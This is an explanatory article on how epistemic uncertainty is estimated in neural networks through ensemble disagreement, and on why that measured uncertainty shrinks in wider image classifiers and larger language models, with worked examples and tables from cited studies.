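# Why measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks in larger neural networks, and what this means for safety-critical use

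## What is epistemic uncertainty, and how is it measured in a neural network?

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty in a prediction that comes from lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and it remains even for someone who knows exactly how the data arise. The distinction has become important for neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training fits to examples. Networks are now used in medicine, driving and other settings where a wrong answer can do harm, and they return an answer to any input, even one unlike anything in their training data. A reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty would flag such answers, so that a doctor could recheck a scan or a car could slow down.

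Epistemic uncertainty can't be observed directly in a network, so researchers usually estimate it by training several networks separately and measuring how much their predictions disagree. In many experiments, this disagreement falls as the networks grow, even where accuracy hardly changes. Kirsch (2024) named this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. The falling estimate might mean that larger networks leave less unknown, or that the estimate no longer tracks epistemic uncertainty. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires knowing exactly what the estimate measures.

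### A coin and a Swahili word

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, introduce the two kinds of uncertainty with a pair of questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it, while the uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because studying the coin would not improve the forecast. The probability alone does not show which kind is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the difference may not matter to someone who must decide immediately. It matters when a system can decline to answer or collect more information.

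Epistemic uncertainty can be defined by its source, lack of knowledge. Many textbooks instead define it as the part of uncertainty that more information can remove, which makes it hard to separate from noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes of object may overlap when a learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly once it has a second, so what looked like noise was due to a missing measurement. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises a further difficulty about where the new data come from. Suppose a hidden switch determines the outcome in one region, and all the training data come from another region where the switch has no effect. A billion more observations from the second region would provide no information about the switch, while a single noise-free observation from the first would reveal its setting. The uncertainty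 comes entirely from ignorance, yet more of the same data never reduces it. Defining epistemic uncertainty by its source avoids having to call this case noise.

### The disagreement score

Measuring epistemic uncertainty takes two steps, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) distinguish in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. First, a method produces a set of differing predictions, and then a measure summarises them as a number.

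Suppose an ensemble has M trained networks and there are C possible classes. For a given input, member m assigns probability pₘ(c) to class c, and the pooled prediction is the average over the members, p̄(c) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(c). The entropy H of a set of probabilities is a standard measure of how spread out they are. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

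- Total uncertainty, or predictive entropy, is the entropy of the pooled prediction: H[p̄] = −Σ p̄(c) ln p̄(c), with the sum running over the classes.
- Mean member entropy is the average of the members' own entropies: (1/M) Σ H[pₘ], with the sum running over the members. Practitioners read it as aleatoric uncertainty.
- The disagreement score is the difference: I = H[p̄] − (1/M) Σ H[pₘ]. Practitioners read it as epistemic uncertainty.

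The difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member. If we pick a member at random and draw a class from its probabilities, the score is the average amount by which learning which member we picked would reduce our uncertainty about the class. If all members predict the same probabilities, learning which one we picked doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so the score is zero. The score is never negative, and it is at most the smaller of ln C and ln M.

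In an ensemble with two members and two classes, suppose one member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). The pooled prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. Each member's prediction has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, so the disagreement score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The table compares this case with three others.

| Predictions of the two members | Total uncertainty | Mean member entropy | Disagreement score |
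|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Two members that both predict (0.5, 0.5) have the same total uncertainty as the first pair but a score of zero. That score is correct for a coin toss, but it would be wrong for "kichwa" if both members had simply learned to hedge by predicting even probabilities. Members that both predict (0.9, 0.1) also score zero, whether the prediction is right or wrong, so the score does not reflect errors that all members share.

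A more technical criticism is that mutual information can be small even when members favour opposite classes. The pair (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) scores only 0.020, because each prediction is already spread out. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether mutual information is an appropriate measure and whether total uncertainty splits into two parts that add up to it. Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternatives that compare the members pair by pair, but these have drawbacks too. The best-known alternative can grow without limit when one member gives almost no probability to a class to which another gives appreciable probability. Kirsch defends mutual information for its theoretical basis and its record in practice, and it remains the usual choice. Not all published scores are in nats. Fellaji and Pennerath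 (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, divide by ln C so that scores run from 0 to 1, which would turn the 0.368 above into 0.53.

### Where the members come from

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the most common source of members, the deep ensemble, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several networks of the same design, five by default, and average the predicted probabilities. Each network starts from its own random weights and sees the data in its own shuffled order, but all of them train on the full dataset. Older ensemble methods often give every member a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, and noted that a resample of the usual kind contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. The members of a standard deep ensemble therefore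 differ only through chance in the training procedure, which is often enough to produce distinct networks. Gillis and Trappenberg report the common explanation that large networks can fit the same data in many distinct ways, and runs from different starting points settle on different ones. An ensemble of M members requires M complete training runs.

Monte Carlo dropout requires less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step, and engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They pass the same input through the network repeatedly, with a different random subset switched off each time, and treat the outputs as the predictions of different ensemble members. One of their demonstrations used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide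 from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. When a network with dropout off extrapolated far beyond the data, it gave an absurd value with no sign that it was doubtful. The same network still gave an absurd answer with dropout on, but its outputs varied widely between passes, which showed that the answer was uncertain. The weakness of the method is that its members are all similar, because they share one set of weights. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

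For regression, where the network predicts a quantity and not a class, variance takes the place of entropy. Each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², the latter being its estimate of the noise. If μ̄ is the average of the means, then

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The first term, the average noise estimate, represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the scatter of the means, represents epistemic uncertainty. If one member predicts 10 and another 14, each with a noise variance of 4, both terms equal 4 and the total is 8. When the members' predictions are bell curves of equal width, the mutual information, the other measure of epistemic uncertainty, is at most ½ ln(1 + E/A), where E is the scatter of the means and A is the average noise variance. Both measures then rise and fall with the distance between the members' predictions. Kirsch warns that they can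 diverge when predictions have several peaks or when the noise varies strongly.

### What the members are meant to represent

The theory behind all this is Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible settings of the weights, and updates it on the data D by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

Here w stands for one setting of all the weights, p(w) for its prior probability, p(D | w) for how well those weights account for the data, and p(D) for a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The posterior, p(w | D), describes how plausible each network is given the data. If the plausible networks disagree about an input, the data have not settled the answer for that input. The ideal disagreement score would average over the whole posterior.

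No one can compute the posterior exactly for a network of any substantial size, so researchers treat the members of an ensemble as random draws from it. Kirsch's case for this is that random starting weights and noise in the training procedure both make the members vary, while weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, acts somewhat like a prior. The resemblance is reasonable but inexact, because an ensemble samples the networks that its training recipe tends to produce. A recipe that reliably produced nearly identical networks would give an epistemic uncertainty score near zero, however many other networks fitted the data equally well.

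### How researchers test a score

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A network is well calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns 80 percent, about 80 percent turn out as predicted. Researchers commonly measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration differs from accuracy, since an accurate network can be miscalibrated and an inaccurate one well calibrated. Calibration also differs from epistemic uncertainty. Someone who knows no Swahili can be perfectly calibrated by answering "one half" to every question in a long list like the one about "kichwa".

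Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging kinds of input that were absent from the training data. In a typical test, researchers train networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then show them house numbers from street photographs. None of CIFAR-10's ten labels fits a house number. If the disagreement score works, it should be higher on the house numbers than on new photographs of animals and vehicles.

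AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that performance. It is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. For example, if two ordinary inputs score 0.10 and 0.20, and two out-of-distribution inputs score 0.15 and 0.40, the out-of-distribution input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because only the order of the scores matters, dividing them all by a hundred leaves the AUROC at 0.75, but an alarm set to go off at 0.12 would then never sound. An experiment can therefore show a collapse in the size of the scores without a loss of ranking power, or the reverse.

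### The estimate and the thing it estimates

The disagreement score is an estimate, and its error can be large even under ideal conditions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats it as an estimate of how much a model's predictive entropy would fall if the model received unlimited further data. The paper tests this on models simple enough for exact Bayesian updating, so approximations in the computation cannot explain the error. With few data points, the score was still a poor guide to the actual fall in entropy. Estimating the effect of future data requires simulating those data from the model's current beliefs, which are a poor basis for simulation when the model has seen little data. The error shrank as the data accumulated.

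In Young's noisy version of the hidden switch, the correct answer is known and the score moves away from it during training. The switch is equally likely to be on or off, and in the region of interest it makes the outcome either 90 or 10 percent likely. All the available observations come from the region where the switch has no effect, so two hypotheses remain, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with equal weight. The true epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0.368 nats, as in the worked example, and training does not change it because it is a property of the problem. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the task and repeated the experiment ten times. The average disagreement score was 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

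Measured epistemic uncertainty falls because the training objective rewards the best single forecast. Without knowledge of the switch, that forecast is (0.5, 0.5), and with enough training every ensemble member produces it. The ensemble has moved from the first row of the table towards the second. Total uncertainty is still 0.693, but the formula now attributes nearly all of it to noise. Checking calibration would not reveal the mistake, because (0.5, 0.5) is perfectly calibrated in this problem.

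Young's result applies only where training determines a single best forecast that every member converges on, as when networks learn from many instances of a problem at once. An ordinary deep ensemble is trained on one fixed dataset, which usually leaves several answers possible away from the data. In that setting, Young's analysis of a simple linear model shows that the disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Neither result involved network size, so neither explains why larger networks disagree less. They do show that the score can fall by a factor of several hundred while the uncertainty does not change. A drop in the score as networks grow is therefore direct evidence only that the members have come to agree, and a separate argument is needed to show that less remains unknown.

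## Does the measured uncertainty shrink as image classifiers grow?

Measured uncertainty usually shrinks as image classifiers grow, at least when they grow wider, with more units in each layer. The extra units raise a network's capacity, so it can represent a richer set of functions. Most of the experiments use small images and simple networks, because measuring uncertainty at each network size requires training a whole ensemble. There is less evidence from larger networks, but it mostly agrees. Making networks deeper, by adding layers, seems to increase measured uncertainty.

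### Wider networks on small images

Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten simple networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers between its input and output. They varied the width of these layers and the number of training images, and for each combination they averaged the disagreement score over a set of test images. They then repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout, passing each image through the network 30 times.

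On MNIST, both methods gave lower scores when a network of a given width was trained on more images, as expected. They also gave lower scores when the network was made wider and the training set stayed the same. This surprised Fellaji and Pennerath, who had reasoned that a richer network can fit the same data in more ways and should therefore produce more disagreement. Accuracy did not drop in the wider networks, so failed training does not explain the low scores.

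In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, a second paper from the same month, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) counted how often the score moved in the expected direction. They used five sizes of network, from 128 and 64 units in the two hidden layers to 2,048 and 1,024, and training sets ranging from 0.5 percent of the available images to all of them. For each training set, they compared every network with the next larger one. They also used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the larger network had the higher score.

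| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0% | 17.3% | 15.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidential deep learning | 5.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |

Label smoothing trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the labelled class. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. It has no ensemble members whose predictions could converge, yet its measured epistemic uncertainty usually fell as the network grew, too.

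If width had no effect on the score, the figures would be near 50 percent. They imply 52 comparisons per dataset, so 17.3 percent means nine exceptions. The comparisons are not independent, since each middle-sized network appears in two of them, and a tiny change counts as much as a large one. Still, the pattern is too consistent to be an accident of a few training runs. It also did not depend on weight decay. When Fellaji and colleagues repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 runs without it, none of the standard methods showed the expected rise with size, and the only method that did was one they had designed to keep the members in disagreement.

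These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. Kirsch measured the size for MNIST, again with ensembles of ten two-layer networks. The narrowest networks had 64 and 32 hidden units, or about 53,000 weights. The widest had 128 times as many units in each layer, or about 40 million weights. Every network trained for 100 passes through the data with the same settings. Kirsch then computed the average score on three datasets: new MNIST digits; Dirty-MNIST, which contains many ambiguous digits; and Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothing are out-of-distribution.

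| Width | Score on MNIST | Accuracy on MNIST | Score on Dirty-MNIST | Score on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.0397 | 98.0% | 0.183 | 0.228 |
| ×2 | 0.0305 | 98.4% | 0.176 | 0.225 |
| ×4 | 0.0233 | 98.6% | 0.149 | 0.192 |
| ×8 | 0.0182 | 98.5% | 0.125 | 0.162 |
| ×32 | 0.0110 | 98.7% | 0.0838 | 0.110 |
| ×64 | 0.0104 | 98.6% | 0.0882 | 0.114 |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 98.5% | 0.0805 | 0.110 |

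The score falls by about three quarters on digits and by about half on clothing. Accuracy stays near 98 percent, but the error rate still drops by a quarter, from 2.0 to 1.5 percent. That drop is much smaller than the fall in the score on digits.

Most of the fall happens by ×32. Beyond that, the score on digits declines slowly, and the score on clothing ends at its ×32 level. Between ×32 and ×64, the score rises slightly on both Fashion-MNIST and Dirty-MNIST. The table gives one average per width and no error bars, so these rises could be chance variation between training runs. Nothing in the table suggests that the score on unfamiliar images would reach zero at any practical width.

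An average over a test set can also obscure which images changed. Suppose 98 of 100 images each score 0.02 and the other two each score 1.0, for an average of about 0.04. If the easy images drop to zero and the hard ones do not change, the average halves, but the score is still as informative about the two images that matter. A similar effect may explain part of the fall on MNIST digits, most of which are easy. This explanation is less plausible for Fashion-MNIST, where every image is of a kind the networks have never seen.

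### Low scores after little training

Fellaji and Pennerath found a second anomaly on CIFAR-10. Ensembles of large networks trained on only a few images had low disagreement scores, although their epistemic uncertainty should have been highest because they had so little data to learn from. The highest scores lay along a diagonal of the grid, from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot of data. Fellaji and Pennerath named the low region for large networks and small training sets the "epistemic uncertainty hole".

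The hole also appears in networks with more than two layers. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on portions of CIFAR-10. Additional data lowered the average score once the training set had at least a thousand images, but raised it when the set was smaller. With large training sets, the score was clearly higher on images the ensemble misclassified than on those it got right. With small ones, the two groups had similar scores, so the score was little help in identifying errors.

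The second paper's results show the same anomaly. When Fellaji and colleagues moved from one training set to the next larger one, the deep ensemble's score fell in every comparison on MNIST and in 88 percent on SVHN, but in only 42 percent on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a pretrained ResNet34 turned each photograph into 512 numbers, and the small networks learned to classify those. The hole therefore appears both with and without pretrained features.

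Fellaji and colleagues attribute the hole to the training recipe, which all the members share and whose penalties and conventions largely determine the predictions when data are scarce. The hole was most visible with label smoothing, which pulls every member towards the same even probabilities. The length of training may also contribute. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for 200 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, whatever the size of the training set, so at a fixed batch size a network trained on 200 images receives a two-hundredth as many weight updates as one trained on 40,000. Some members in the hole may have agreed because none had moved far from their initial, near-even predictions. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of scarce data.

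Some irregularity at small sample sizes may be real. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tests image classifiers on data whose true class probabilities are known, so it can measure how far a network's predictions are from the truth without relying on disagreement. That distance generally shrinks as a power of the number of training images. In one experiment, however, it jumped when the training set grew to between roughly 2,000 and 10,000 images, then resumed its decline. More data can therefore make a classifier temporarily worse, and a rise in the score over that range would correctly reflect the larger error. This could explain a bump in the score, but not why an ensemble trained on almost no data would show little disagreement.

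The hole and the effect of width are separate findings, though both involve low scores in large networks. On MNIST, the score fell with width at every training set size, but there was no hole. The hole is more clearly a measurement failure, because a network trained on a few hundred photographs still has much to learn about CIFAR-10. The fall with width at a fixed amount of data is harder to judge, since wider networks often generalise better.

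### Larger architectures

Fellaji and colleagues left open whether their result extends beyond simple networks. Kirsch's evidence on width comes from the MNIST networks. He also studied large image classifiers, but in those experiments he regrouped or split up trained networks and did not compare ensembles of different widths.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, provide the closest thing to an independent replication on modern architectures. They trained four EfficientNet models, with 4 million to 41 million weights, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. As the networks grew, the disagreement score and the mean member entropy both fell, while accuracy and the detection of image classes withheld from training improved. They trained each network until its performance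 on validation data levelled off, rather than using one fixed schedule for all sizes.

The disagreement score also fell as a share of total uncertainty, reaching about 20 percent in the largest networks. This matters because a fall in the score alone might only mean that all forms of uncertainty shrink together as a classifier improves. But Christensen and colleagues identified a mathematical quirk in which the share can itself fall as total uncertainty falls. Suppose nine of ten members are certain of one class, and the tenth gives another class a probability of 0.5. Total uncertainty is 0.199 nats and the disagreement score is 0.129, or 65 percent of it. If the tenth member instead gives the other class a probability of 0.01, total uncertainty is 0.0079 and the score is 0.0023, or 29 percent.

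These are the largest shares possible at those levels of total uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues proved this for two classes and conjecture a corresponding limit for more. The formula therefore forces the score's share down as predictions approach certainty. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so the formula explains part of the falling share. Adding ensemble members loosens the constraint, and the score's share rose when Christensen and colleagues did this. The raw score also tends to be too low when there are few members. Neither effect of ensemble size can explain the falls that Fellaji and colleagues or Kirsch found in deep ensembles, because those used ten members at every width.

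The broadest survey of architectures, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), predates the name "collapse". It covers more than a thousand ensembles of four networks each, most of them mixing different designs, for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It measures disagreement by the spread, the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. The spread is zero when all members predict the same probabilities. The best networks differed much less than the weaker ones and made nearly identical predictions.

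That survey is weaker evidence about size than it first appears. Abe and colleagues name VGG 11 among the weaker, more varied designs and DenseNet 161 among the stronger, more uniform ones. In their standard ImageNet versions, VGG 11 has about 133 million weights and DenseNet 161 about 29 million, so the contrast between them follows accuracy, not the number of weights. Accurate, confident classifiers leave little room for their predictions to differ, so a comparison that lets accuracy vary cannot isolate the effect of size. Kirsch's MNIST table comes closer to isolating it, but on a much easier task.

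In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report that uncertainty estimates in vision tasks change predictably as models and datasets grow.

### Depth, and very narrow networks

Making a network deeper seems to increase its measured uncertainty. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-10 into halves of 25,000 images, trained a network on each half and measured the variance between their predictions. Among ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers built from the same type of block, the deeper networks had higher variance on both ordinary and artificially corrupted test images. The differences were small, around 0.01, but in the opposite direction to the trend for width. EfficientNets become deeper and wider together as they grow, so the fall that Christensen and colleagues found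 is a net effect of both changes.

Increasing width does not always lower the variance either. When Yang and colleagues varied the width of a 34-layer ResNet from an eighth of the standard width to four times it, the variance rose and then fell. The same pattern appeared in simple networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A very narrow network can represent few functions, so different runs can't diverge much, and some extra width lets them diverge more. The experiments on collapse mostly start with networks already past the peak.

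Yang and colleagues trained their networks on different images, so their variance combines the effect of the data with the effect of chance in training. These two effects change differently as networks get wider, and their combined variance is not the quantity that a deep ensemble measures.

### Which part of the variation falls

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, separated the two parts six years before the papers on collapse. Let h be a network's prediction, S the training set and O the chance elements of training, such as the random starting weights. Then

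Var(h) = E_S[Var_O(h | S)] + Var_S(E_O[h | S]).

The first term is the variance between training runs on the same data, averaged over possible datasets. The second is the variance between datasets, after averaging over many runs on each one.

For example, suppose every network trained on one sample of photographs gives a certain image a 0.7 probability of being a cat, while every network trained on another sample gives it 0.5. The first term is zero because networks trained on the same data agree. The second is 0.01 because the prediction depends on the training sample. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a deep ensemble captures only the first kind of variation. The members of an ensemble trained on either sample would therefore all agree.

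Neal and colleagues estimated both terms for networks with a single hidden layer, using ten random starts on each of ten training sets at every width. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the variance between runs fell steadily with width once the networks were overparameterised, with more weights than they needed to fit the training data exactly. The variance between datasets rose slowly and then levelled off, and it made up most of the total in wide networks.

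The total variance fell with width even when Neal and colleagues trained on only 100 MNIST digits. In that experiment they tuned the step size separately for each width, so the drop is unlikely to come from a step size that happened to suit the wide networks. They also fitted networks to 80 noisy points on a sine wave. The fitted curves differed visibly from run to run at a width of 15 units and were much more alike at 10,000. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, the trend was different when the networks grew in depth.

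These networks were simple, and variance is not mutual information, so the split may not carry over exactly to the disagreement score. But it shows how the score could fall while some uncertainty remains. A deep ensemble measures how much the outcome of training depends on chance, and widening a network reduces that dependence. The prediction can still depend just as much on which examples the training set happens to contain, which an ensemble trained on one dataset cannot measure.

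## Does it also happen in language models and graph networks?

Disagreement between ensemble members also falls as language models grow, but slowly. In the broadest set of measurements, models ten times larger show 63 to 83 percent as much disagreement. The amount the models still have to learn appears to shrink faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of it. Graph networks make predictions about linked things, such as the atoms in a molecule. Their ensemble members, by contrast, barely disagree even at ordinary sizes, and this low disagreement does seem to understate the real uncertainty.

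### Power laws for uncertainty

Researchers often describe the effect of scale with a power law, y ∝ x^−γ, where x is a size and y is a quantity that depends on it. Every tenfold increase in x divides y by 10^γ, so ten times the data leaves 10 percent of the uncertainty if γ is 1 and 79 percent if γ is 0.1. Classical statistics predicts that γ is 1 for epistemic variance in simple models, where enough data single out one setting of the parameters. This prediction does not apply to large neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same function.

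Rosso and colleagues looked for such laws by experiment. They trained ResNets and WideResNets on 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of CIFAR-10, using Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles of five or ten members. They also trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on up to 1.2 million shrunken ImageNet photographs. Total uncertainty, mean member entropy and the disagreement score all roughly followed power laws in the amount of data. The exponents varied with the architecture, the method and the training settings, in ways that theory could not predict. In a toy problem with two-dimensional points and a 50-unit network, the exponent approached the classical value of 1. But when they trained ResNets with a technique that favors flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change it, the dropout passes disagreed more as the data increased.

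Their language experiments were smaller. They trained a two-layer version of GPT-2 on addition modulo 97, using between 5 and 90 percent of the possible sums, and clear trends emerged only after very long training. They also fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, on growing sets of questions, but the uncertainty stayed flat, with an exponent of about zero. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data were too few to matter compared with the much larger pretraining set. Their method also covered only a small set of added weights, so it could not measure uncertainty in the rest of the model.

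They conclude that even large datasets typically do not make epistemic uncertainty negligible. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports the extrapolations. Four training sets whose sizes span a fourfold range can't distinguish a power law from many other smooth curves, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off units at the same rate however much data the network has seen. But if separately trained networks still give different probabilities for the same input, some epistemic uncertainty remains, because at most one of them can be right.

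The results for model size were less regular than those for data. The first version of the paper reported no clear trend across a range of ResNets. A revision from February 2026 reported that the uncertainty of vision transformers fell slowly as the models grew, with exponents below 0.2. The uncertainty of ResNets rose with size under a method that learns a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, but not under Monte Carlo dropout. ResNets grow mainly by adding layers, and Yang and colleagues found that extra depth raises the variance between networks, which may partly explain the ResNet results.

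### Splitting a language model's loss

A falling uncertainty score is hard to interpret without an independent measure of the model's epistemic uncertainty. In language models, the loss can provide one, because researchers have studied closely how it changes with model size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses the loss to estimate how much of a model's epistemic uncertainty an ensemble can detect.

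A language model reads some text, the context, and assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on that token is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the average loss splits into two parts:

L(q) = E + average KL(p ‖ q).

The first part, E, is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would incur because text itself is not fully predictable. The second part is the avoidable loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match.

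Suppose a language has two equally common contexts, and the next token is always "x" after one and always "y" after the other. A model that ignores the context and always predicts (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.693 nats. Because the context fully determines the next token, E is zero and the whole loss is avoidable. The model is also perfectly calibrated, since each token appears half the time.

The avoidable loss counts as epistemic uncertainty only if the model is calibrated. In a miscalibrated model, part of that loss comes from wrongly scaled probabilities, and rescaling them would remove it without adding any knowledge. In a fully calibrated model, the avoidable loss equals the mutual information between the context and the next token, given the model's prediction. This is the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction.

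Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested calibration by fitting corrections that could adjust a model's probabilities without seeing the text. On their own small models, which read text one byte at a time, the corrections recovered less than 1 percent of the estimated avoidable loss. On 45 public models, a simple correction to the probability of the likeliest token recovered less than 0.05 percent of the total loss, and flexible corrections to all the probabilities recovered less than 0.34 percent. These results give no sign of a large calibration error, but they don't prove that the models are calibrated, because other corrections might recover more.

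The next step brings in the ensemble. Let L̄ be the average loss of the members and L_pool the loss of their pooled prediction. The members' avoidable loss is then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

The first bracket is the spread, the loss that pooling removes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part of the epistemic loss because it comes from differences between members. They call the second bracket the invisible part, which remains after pooling because the members share it, and attribute it mainly to limited capacity. If no network of a given size can represent the true probabilities, disagreement among such networks cannot reveal the gap. The measured quantity also includes errors from shared training data and imperfect optimisation.

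They pool by averaging the members' log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one, so the spread depends only on the predictions and not on which token came next. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) pool to (0.5, 0.5) and have a spread of 0.511 nats. This equals the members' average avoidable loss if the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5). If the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), the average avoidable loss is 0.879 nats, and the spread leaves out 0.368 of it. The predictions are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them alone could tell the cases apart.

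The usual disagreement score differs from this spread, but the two are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close together. They also fell at similar rates in every model family where Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared them, so the team's findings about the spread also apply to the disagreement score.

### How fast each part shrinks

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assembled 72 ensembles from public language models and added their own byte-level models. They tested them on 96 passages from an August 2026 crawl of the web, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the text in training. The table shows the smallest and largest models in three families whose members differ only in their random seeds. It omits two very small DataDecide sizes that were also excluded from the fitted law. The spread is corrected for the number of members, since small ensembles understate disagreement. The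 avoidable loss was calculated using an assumed irreducible loss of 0.334 nats per byte.

| Family and parameter count | Members | Avoidable loss (nats per byte) | Spread (nats per byte) | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 6 | 0.581 | 0.0471 | 8.1% |
| Pythia, 405 million | 8 | 0.254 | 0.0297 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4 text), 76 million | 3 | 0.354 | 0.0336 | 9.5% |
| DataDecide (C4 text), 1.28 billion | 3 | 0.176 | 0.0208 | 11.8% |
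| Delphi, 447 million | 3 | 0.331 | 0.0309 | 9.3% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.113 | 0.0162 | 14.4% |

In each family, the spread falls as the models get larger, but the avoidable loss falls faster, so a larger share of that loss shows up in the spread. Even in the largest Delphi models, more than 85 percent of the avoidable loss does not show up there. An ensemble of these models would therefore greatly understate their epistemic uncertainty. Their size is not the cause, since ensembles of the smaller models in the table would understate it more.

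In the six families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, the spread falls as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part falls faster than the spread in every family, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33.

The individual exponents are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. For Pythia, the main fit covers five model sizes and gives 0.138, while a fit without the two smallest sizes gives 0.200. The main fit also excludes training runs with unusually high loss, and including them gives 0.169. All three exponents describe a slow decline, but they lead to very different predictions for models a thousand times larger.

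Most of the families also confound model size with the amount of training data. The largest Delphi model, for example, trained on about 130 times as much text as the smallest. Pythia is the cleanest test, because every size trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The byte-level models suggest that this confounding may not matter much, because further training changed the spread little once they had trained on about 25 bytes of text per parameter.

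The gap between the two exponents is widest for Qwen, a family of Chinese models, at 0.118 for the visible part and 0.276 for the invisible part. A tenfold larger model therefore keeps 10^−0.118, or about 76 percent, of the visible part and 10^−0.276, or about 53 percent, of the invisible part. Suppose the smaller model has an avoidable loss of 100 units, of which 20 are visible as disagreement. The larger model has about 15 visible units and 42 invisible ones, so disagreement falls by about a quarter, but its share of the avoidable loss rises from 20 to about 26 percent.

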